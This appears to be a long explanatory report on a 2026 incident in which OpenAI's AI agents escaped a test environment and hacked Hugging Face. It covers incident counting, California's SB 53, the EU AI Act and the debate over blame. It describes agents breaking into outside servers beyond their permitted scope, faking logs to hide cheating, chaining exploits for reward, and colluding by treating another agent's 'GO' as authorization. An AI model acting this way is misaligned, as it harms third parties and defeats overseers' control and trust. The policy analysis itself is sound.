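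Many of these would not be security incidents under the federal definition. When a lab has a model attack a sealed test system and the attempt fails, the test has worked. Verizon's 2026 dataset contains about 31,000 incidents, so a reader who compared the two figures would think that two AI labs had nearly as many incidents as everyone else combined.

The unit is as uncertain as the threshold. The cases already made public can each produce a small number or a large one.

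| Case | Smallest count | Larger counts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | 1 incident | 10 runs; 19 actions |
| Anthropic's July disclosure | 3 organizations | 6 runs |
| Hugging Face | 1 intrusion | About 700 agents; about 17,600 recorded actions |
| German wiki | 1 website | More than 15,000 edits |

If the sources counted individual actions, Hugging Face and the wiki alone would account for more than 32,000. If they counted test runs, the total would depend heavily on how many runs each lab does. Axios reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test that it could not otherwise solve. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 "incidents", and a lab that did half as many runs would look twice as safe because it would have half as many incidents to report.

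The story was still newsworthy because its sources said that many cases had not become public, that some had happened outside tests, and that the severity was comparable to OpenAI's recent disclosures, which included agents posting 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breaching an Australian government website. A few dozen more cases like these would matter far more than thousands of failed attempts, but the total doesn't separate the two. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) added "Some Involving Government Sites" to its headline, which placed the best-documented cases beside a number that mostly counted other kinds of events.

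Several organizations have tried to set a threshold for what counts as an incident. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, classed the summer's break-ins as an "incident" because they had done direct harm (*AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, 2026). By that standard, most of the tens of thousands would not count as incidents. AISI's case might not count either, although a model had spent days trying to deceive real people.

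Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a different approach in August. Members would have to report unauthorized access, data breaches, and cases where an agent keeps probing a target after suspicion arises, according to thenote.app's *Tech giants are pushing for a new AI agent incident reporting framework*, a summary of the Axios article. The last category is valuable because it doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeded. It would probably cover Opus 4.7, which continued after writing that its target was real, but not a model that tried once to get past a barrier in a sealed test.

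## Whether the law required a report in California and the European Union

By the summer of 2026, laws in California and the European Union already required AI developers to report certain serious events to an authority. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. But California concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and European lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incident.

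### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES, which also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. The full text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It lists four kinds of incident:

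- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

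The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

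Because of the injury requirement, if spies copied the weights of OpenAI's best model and nobody got hurt, the theft would not fall under the only category that mentions weights. Many security specialists would call such a theft one of the worst breaches a lab could suffer. The 2023 breach, in which a hacker copied details from OpenAI's internal forum, would have been even further from qualifying because he took no weights.

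A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES can be very short. The law's reporting section, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The maximum fine under the law is $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit news site.

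Members of the public can also file reports through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. So Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion itself, although on July 16 it would have struggled to explain why the incident qualified, since it didn't know whose model was involved. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

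### Testing the Hugging Face intrusion against the definition

The intrusion closely fits California's description of a catastrophic risk, except in size. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. But nobody died or was injured, and nobody has suggested that the damage came close to $1 billion, even counting intangible property such as code and data, as the law does. That rules out the three categories that depend on injury or catastrophic harm.

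The deception category is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require that anyone get hurt. It excludes evaluations, but only those meant to bring out the behavior it covers, which is deceiving the developer to get around its controls. No other category has this exclusion. Early news coverage described a much broader exclusion, which suggested that the deception category couldn't apply. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local later described the reporting duty as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation".

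The exclusion probably doesn't apply. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack an assigned target, and the agents' instructions limited them to one specified weakness. Such a test isn't meant to get agents to cheat and then hide it. OpenAI could reply that it prompted the models to use "complex attack paths", so the test was meant to bring out ways around security controls in general. But those controls would have been the target's, and OpenAI surely did not mean to test whether its models would deceive OpenAI.

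It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. The investigators found that the agents tried to conceal their cheating, and Mission Local notes that they faked parts of their activity logs. They were apparently trying to fool an imagined scoring program rather than OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI would have run such a program, and the law covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" a developer's controls or monitoring, whether or not they succeed. On the other hand, the agents may have been trying to get a better score without trying to escape OpenAI's supervision.

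The last requirement is that the deception show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 gives no method or baseline for measuring the increase. Someone who agrees with Cotra that the attack was a major warning shot could easily conclude that the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack had gone up. Someone else could point out that the agents were trying to get information about a test, which is much less serious than trying to shut down a bank.

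OpenAI had to make this judgment before anyone else could, because only it had the transcripts. Counting from July 20, when it learned its models were responsible, it had until August 4 to file. It had a reasonable argument for not reporting, but the case was less clear-cut than either KQED or Mission Local suggested.

Anthropic's models also broke into outside organizations, but the company found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so they seem to fall outside the deception category as well as the others. The Google and Meta incidents probably fall outside them all too, judging by what those companies have published.

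### "Did not meet the threshold"

On August 10, the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In the quoted remark, Snow did not say which part of the definition the incident failed to meet. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing was still limited.

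Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when the legislature passed it. She added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her first remark is a partial defense of the law, because the legislature was preparing for future dangers and set the bar above anything that had yet happened. But it also means lawmakers designed a reporting system they expected to produce few or no reports at first. They could learn little from it about how models behaved below the threshold, where they might have seen early signs of a catastrophe.

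Cal OES defended the result in September, when a spokesperson said in a statement to Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident. That principle is sensible because AI companies have ordinary incidents all the time, such as lost laptops and stolen passwords, and other laws already cover many of them. If companies had to report every incident, an emergency office would have to find the few important reports among many thousands.

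But hardly anyone was asking for that. The state could require labs to report a model breaking into another company without making them report an employee losing a laptop, because the two are easy to tell apart. The spokesperson explained why California needs a threshold, but not why it should be 50 deaths.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. In September he told Mission Local that the intrusion would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Nobody can test Wiener's claim, and he was running for Congress when he made it. The audits might have helped by giving someone outside OpenAI a reason to look at its test environment before July.

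### Other duties under SB 53

Besides requiring reports of critical safety incidents, SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. OpenAI may therefore have had to tell the state something about its research models even though it did not have to report the intrusion. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether it did.

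The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. This part of SB 53 comes closest to regulating the wording of a disclosure. One could argue that OpenAI's phrase "highly isolated environment" was a misleading statement about how it managed such a risk. But the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and OpenAI explained in the same sentence that the environment had a path to an internal server. The rule would not cover a misleading statement about a breach unconnected to catastrophic risk.

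California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Mission Local. The investigation could in principle cover these other duties, which Cal OES's finding about the reporting threshold would not settle. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Members of Congress have also demanded key records from the company, "to little avail".

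OpenAI talked to the authorities without waiting for a subpoena. In July, a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the incident, according to KQED. This was a change from 2023, when its executives chose not to tell the FBI about the stolen design details. But the public does not know what OpenAI told the authorities, or when.

### Proposals to lower the threshold

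On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes. OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and developers to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

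The first half of this proposal would achieve little by itself, because SB 53 already covers models that are not on sale, and the report form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. OpenAI had no duty to report, mainly because nobody was hurt. The second half would make a real difference because it describes the harm by what a model does to an outsider's security rather than by the number of deaths.

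OpenAI's wording would clearly cover the Hugging Face intrusion and most of the break-ins during Irregular's tests. It would probably not cover the German wiki, which anyone can edit and which held no confidential information. It would also leave out what the agents did inside OpenAI in May and June, when they passed notes and took control of a server, because no third party was involved. OpenAI also wants stronger security requirements throughout a model's development, which might catch some of that. But a regulator who had heard about the notes in May could have asked questions before the agents reached Hugging Face.

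California had not amended the law by early December. That month, on the first day of the new legislative session, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, reports that the bill would lower the catastrophic risk threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, let a state agency shut down models in an emergency, and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like those that became public in 2026. The legislature can start moving the bill forward in January.

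The lower death threshold attracted the headline, but it would not have directly required OpenAI to report the intrusion, because no one died. It could matter indirectly, because the deception category depends on an increase in catastrophic risk, and it is much easier to argue that deceptive agents have raised the risk of one death than of more than 50. The proposed duty to disclose loss of control is more important for incidents like this one.

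According to the same story, Bauer-Kahan's office still considers it unclear whether the Hugging Face intrusion met the existing threshold. That position is more cautious than Snow's in August, and it is a better reading of the deception category.

Newsom has moved in the same direction. His administration sent the legislature a report with dozens of recommendations, including baseline safety standards and a "kill switch", and he planned an executive order to speed up the administrative work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called SB 53 a "critical first step" but argued that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

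### The European definition and its deadlines

The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", and a lower threshold. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, quotes the definition. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

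- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough, and some of the other results require no physical injury.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

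Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Most leading Western labs signed it, but Meta did not, as Euronews (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, sets reporting deadlines that depend on what the model's involvement led to.

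| Result | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

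A company has to report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause, and it can note in the report which facts are still missing. It then has to send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories also agree that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which should make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve an early report. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

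The five-day deadline for cyberattacks appears to fit the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so its first report would have been due by July 25. Anthropic identified its first three incidents by July 24 and would have had until July 29, one day before it told the public.

But a lawyer for either lab could point to a difference between the Code and the Act. The Act's definition of "serious incident" lists four harmful results, and "serious cybersecurity breach" is not one of them. The Act's definitions take priority over the Code's. On a strict reading, a cyberattack is therefore a serious incident, subject to the five-day deadline, only if it also leads to one of the four results.

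The argument against the strict reading is stronger. The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting cyberattacks and calls on signatories to interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to control large-scale risks. A rule for reporting cyberattacks would have little point if most of them did not qualify. Still, the strict reading has some merit, and the Code, unlike the Act, is voluntary.

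The incidents may also meet the Act's definition directly. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so a break-in that exposes it could qualify under the third result. Anthropic's worst case is a good candidate because Claude Opus 4.7 copied users' email addresses and chat histories, but much depends on whether the affected company or its users were in the EU, which Anthropic has not disclosed. The Hugging Face case would depend on what personal information was in the datasets and search records that the agents reached. Neither case involved a known death or a lasting failure of critical infrastructure, and the property damage was probably not "serious".

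### Whether testing is exempt

The AI Act may not apply to these incidents at all, because it exempts research, testing and development on AI models that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service. All of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened during tests, and some lawyers think this puts them outside the Act (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

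The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, reported in September that nobody was sure how to apply this exclusion when a model gets out of a test environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI can say that it meant to run a laboratory test and that the model reached real-world systems by accident. The Commission could answer that 41 of Hugging Face's production servers count as real-world conditions.

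If the internet connection was there to make Irregular's tests realistic, as Axios' source said, it is easier to argue that they were tests in real-world conditions from the start. The dispute over the word "misconfiguration" may therefore have legal consequences as well as affecting how the public sees the companies.

The exemption also depends on which model was involved. OpenAI never meant to release its research prototype, but it released GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, that same month. It would be strange if a company could exempt an incident because one of the two models responsible was not meant for release.

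The Commission told MLex that it would assess each incident separately, but that internal use of a model, including the testing that OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market. That interpretation stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and would remove most of the exemption for large labs, since they all use their models internally. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the answer was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption turns out to be broad, because the danger begins when the technology exists, not when a company starts selling it.

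Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that start operating in the real world. This is a good argument about what the law should achieve, but a court would also need support for it in the text. The exclusion for real-world testing provides some, and the Code provides more, because its signatories agreed to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A signatory would find it awkward to claim that the most dangerous part of that period was never covered.

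### Where the Commission's inquiries stand

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened formal proceedings against either. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter expected formal investigations as early as December, though the decision could slip to January.

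The inquiries began informally. On July 31, Reuters reported that the Commission was talking to both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) called this the first reported use of the new powers. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, would not name the recipients but said some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

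OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, which became public in mid-October. According to Stanciuc, the office wanted more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organizations in the EU. On October 9, the European Commission also held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control. The Commission lists Hjalmar Wijk, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion for METR, among the panel's 60 members.

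These requests show that the Commission wanted more information than the companies had given it, but not that either company broke a reporting rule. Incident reports under the Code are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one in July. The possible case Stanciuc describes would be about whether the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The Commission could fine them up to 3% of annual sales for that failure even if it found that they had met every reporting deadline.

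A formal investigation would probably force the Commission to explain how it interprets the research exemption, which every lab needs to know before it has another incident. An investigation would also not be a finding of guilt.

### New York and Congress

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, on December 19, 2025. She credited California's SB 53 as its basis, and CalMatters reported that legislators would rewrite much of the New York law in 2026 to match California's language. Her office announced that developers would have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. Fines would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it will not apply to any of the 2026 incidents. Its short deadline will matter only if it defines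 incidents more broadly than California does, because the deadline does not apply when a developer concludes that an event is not reportable. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on July 22, the day after OpenAI's announcement. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) says the bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. It would cover models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, at companies with $500 million in AI revenue. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, far above California's maximum. The bill was still a proposal in September, when Mission Local noted that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law.

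Klonick, a law professor, thinks the bill's main idea is a poor fit for what happened. OpenAI could already stop its test runs, and its on-call staff decided on June 27 to let them continue, so a legal duty to build an off switch would not have changed that decision. She prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how labs contain their models, and liability for harm to outsiders. She also wrote that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to what labs do internally. That claim is too broad for SB 53, which covers internal use in several places, but she is right that no rule clearly required OpenAI to report this incident.

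### Who learns of a report

Even if OpenAI had filed a report in Sacramento and another in Brussels, the public might have learned nothing from either.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Cal OES; for urgent cases, police or another suitable authority | No access through records requests; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
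| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidentiality rules apply |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidentiality rules apply |

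California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them. The attorney general or Cal OES may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have once the state receives them.

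From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary with anonymized, combined information. Suppose a lab discovers on February 1, 2027 that its model has caused a reportable incident, and files its report by February 16. The public may first hear of the incident in January 2028, as part of a total, without the name of the lab, the model or the victim. The summary is useful for tracking whether incidents are becoming more common, but it is too late and too general to help someone who needs to change a stolen password.

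The EU has a similar arrangement. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of some safety documents when necessary to assess or reduce risks, but this requirement does not cover incident reports.

Secrecy has some advantages. A company is more likely to describe its mistakes frankly, and to include technical details that would help an attacker, if it knows the authority will keep the report confidential. An authority that hears from several companies can also notice patterns that no single company can see. If all four labs that used Irregular had reported to the same office in late July, its staff would quickly have seen that the cases shared a supplier, and would have known about Google seven weeks before the public did.

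But the authority then has to decide whether to tell anyone else. SB 53 requires neither the authority nor the developer to warn the people whose systems a model has entered. Anthropic tried to contact the victims, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion. Under SB 53, a lab in the same position could file a complete report on time and leave the victims unaware of the intrusion.

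KQED pointed out that California's older data breach law requires companies to disclose when hackers have taken people's data, but no comparable rule requires a lab to disclose when its model has broken into someone else's systems. In July, when KQED asked how many labs had kept quiet about such incidents, only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to models getting out of a test environment. Meta and Google made similar admissions within two months, though no California law required them to.

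## The dispute over whether to say the AI or the company did it

Reporting laws in California and the European Union place the duty to report on the company that developed a model, whatever the model did, but journalists and commentators differed on who had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. Some wrote that OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, some that OpenAI's models had, and many that an AI had "gone rogue". The Verge's *The rise of AI 'civilizations' and the fall of corporate responsibility* called the argument a "linguistic battlefield", because the choice of words could shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built.

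### One intrusion in five sentences

The event fits into a headline in at least five ways.

| Sentence | What a reader learns | What is missing | What is wrong or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. | Which company has to answer for it | The models, the test, and the fact that nobody at OpenAI knew at the time | Suggests that employees decided to do it |
| OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test. | What acted, whose it was, and when | How OpenAI ran the test and which warnings it missed | Nothing |
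| A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. | That no person approved the attack | OpenAI and the test | Suggests one machine with aims of its own; about 700 agents took part, and they had started from assigned tasks |
| An attacker used AI agents to hack Hugging Face. | That agents did the work | OpenAI and the test | Nobody had meant to attack Hugging Face |
| A faulty test environment led to a security incident at Hugging Face. | How the models could reach the internet | OpenAI, the models and the break-in | Suggests that the fault was enough by itself |

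People often say that a company did what its software did. If a bank's software charges a customer twice, the customer says the bank did it, and nobody assumes that an employee did it on purpose. But "hacked" usually implies intent, so if a report said that a company hacked something, many readers would think its employees did the hacking. Intent also matters in criminal law. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow News that hacking a website is an offense only if the hacker does it "knowingly".

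The sentence about an attacker resembles Hugging Face's notice of July 16, and it was a reasonable guess until OpenAI came forward. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, would still say there was an attacker, but would name OpenAI. "OpenAI is the threat actor in this case", she said in PBS's interview *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), though she accepted that the company had not wanted to hack Hugging Face.

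The last of the five sentences is the most misleading, although a lawyer could defend every word of it. A flawed server can't steal a password on its own; the agents had to find the flaws, use them to get out, and then attack another company.

"OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test" is the best of the five. A writer could easily add that OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and without monitoring the models' reasoning, which would make it clear that the models acted and OpenAI created the conditions.

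The word "rogue" came mainly from the press. OpenAI did not use it in its July 21 announcement or its August 26 post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But Fatimah (2026) attributed it to the company in the first sentence of *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, just before quoting what Sam Altman actually said, "We had a significant security incident". NPR also attributed the word to OpenAI in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, and added an accusation with the word "blamed".

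Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow News that the companies' message was "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". The wording of OpenAI's July post partly supports this. OpenAI wrote that the models "identified and chained vulnerabilities" and were "hyperfocused", and that the safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", without saying who made that decision. But it also wrote, with "we" as the subject, that it ran the test without its usual filters. The post named OpenAI's own models in its first paragraph, so it is too strong to say that the company blamed the models instead of itself.

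### The case against making the model the actor

Critics of the "rogue AI" story say it hides human choices, makes the product look more impressive, and steers lawmakers to the wrong remedy. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

Most of the facts about human choices support the critics. In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, the writer Eryk Salvaggio points out that OpenAI turned off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them impossible tasks with no way to quit, and let them use a server that had internet access. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The computer scientist Cal Newport blamed the intrusion on OpenAI's "sloppiness" and cited a Financial Times report that the company had been warned of a "breakaway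 hacking incident" and that its staff were "unsurprised" when one happened.

Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, thinks the underlying cause is that researchers at the labs "are locked into a race", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He argues that anything that slows the work, including security, runs against their strongest incentive.

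The best evidence for this part of the case comes from OpenAI. After the intrusion, the company measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. So the conditions that people at OpenAI chose greatly affected what the models did.

Some of the criticism goes further than the evidence supports. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that running hacking tests with safeguards off was "totally normal". Khlaaf told PBS that OpenAI had given the agents "ambiguous goals" and hadn't monitored them, but the outside investigators found that the instructions were clear about which weakness the agents could use. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools also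 raised an alert in June, and the on-call staff let the test continue. This makes OpenAI look worse than if there had been no alert, because its staff chose to continue after a warning.

Klonick focuses on the claim that the story flatters the product. She describes OpenAI's account as an apology that "doubles as an advertisement", because a model that breaks into a real company by accident must be very capable. OpenAI also enrolled the victim in its program that gives security professionals access to its models, which she calls a "sales funnel". When she wrote, investors expected OpenAI to go public soon.

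Klonick calls this "criti-hype", a term borrowed from the technology historian Lee Vinsel. It means criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products, so that a warning about a product's danger also advertises its power. A critic who says that a company's AI could soon take over the world may improve the company's reputation among investors more than its own salespeople could.

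Klonick is careful to say that OpenAI did not stage the intrusion, but a reader quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models". That theory has held up badly, because OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, argued that a company wouldn't invent an incident that made it stop training, though he promised to "eat crow" if the pause turned out to have had another purpose. Not all the publicity was useful to OpenAI either. Klonick reports that Jake Williams of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again.

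Her narrower point, that OpenAI described its own failure in an admiring tone, fits the July post well but the August post less so, because there OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and listed its mistakes. The criti-hype objection also applies better to predictions than to reports of actual events. Once agents have run commands on another company's production servers, saying that they can is no longer grandiose, even if it helps to sell them.

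Hugging Face, like OpenAI, had something to promote. It benefits when people think well of open-weight models, and it had used a Chinese one to analyze the attack. Alexander noted that Hugging Face's chief executive had shared commentary praising the model's "heroic stand", although, as Alexander read it, the model had only gone through the records afterwards. The commentary credited the AI for work that Hugging Face's security staff had directed.

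Klonick thinks people demand a kill switch because they picture an unstoppable machine, and she worries that a bad rule will last. Websites still show cookie notices, years after most people concluded that they do little good, because replacing rules is much harder than writing the first ones. Catalini likewise thinks that talk of what the agents wanted points to "the wrong problem and the wrong solution". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya feared that such talk would help those who want to "shut down open source", according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026).

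This is the weakest of the three claims so far. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his AI Kill Switch Act by warning that AI systems "can go rogue", but the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, which is the first remedy on Klonick's list. Another bill before Congress that summer, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, included reports and audits, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Alexander thought it was too soon to say whether the intrusion had influenced that bill. Fear of rogue AI may produce some bad law, but it has evidently not kept lawmakers from considering the remedies Klonick prefers.

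### The case for describing what the models did

People who want the models named as the actor argue that if the public hears only about a containment failure, it won't learn how these models behave when containment fails.

Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answers several readers who thought there was nothing to explain. One wrote that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". Another said the model was merely repeating the hacker stories in its training data. The columnist replies that a company under attack won't much care where the software got the idea, and that if science fiction in the training data can produce real break-ins, that is a reason to worry more. He doesn't excuse OpenAI, which he says "essentially left its models unattended for days on end". He holds that the labs are responsible for their models and don't fully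 control them.

Alexander argues that the ordinary form of misalignment is obeying an instruction in a way its author would never have accepted. This is a response to the argument that the AI was only doing what it was told. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it follows the instruction by destroying the world to get the material.

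Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, compares the July case with those from six months earlier, when the typical documented cheating involved one agent that changed a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together for days. Describing both only as "a flaw in the test environment" would leave out the change she thought most important.

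A description limited to the sandbox would leave out some of OpenAI's own findings. In a separate training task, the company found, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the original through an unknown flaw, copied it and received a high reward. Similar attempts became more common during a training run that contributed to the research prototype. In another finding, relevant to any business that runs several agents at once, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorization.

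These findings are about OpenAI as well as the models' behavior, because the company trained the models and gave the rewards. Catalini complained in Axios that the agents were "solving the problem we repeatedly benchmaxxed them on" (trained them to score well on), a claim about both how they behave and where they learned it. Readers who hear nothing about the behavior have no reason to ask about the training, so a company could benefit from the phrase "containment failure" as much as from "rogue AI".

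The people who stress behavior have weak points too. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody has a scale for measuring that, and some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months. She later explained that she expected agents by then to be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, which might lead to a takeover afterwards.

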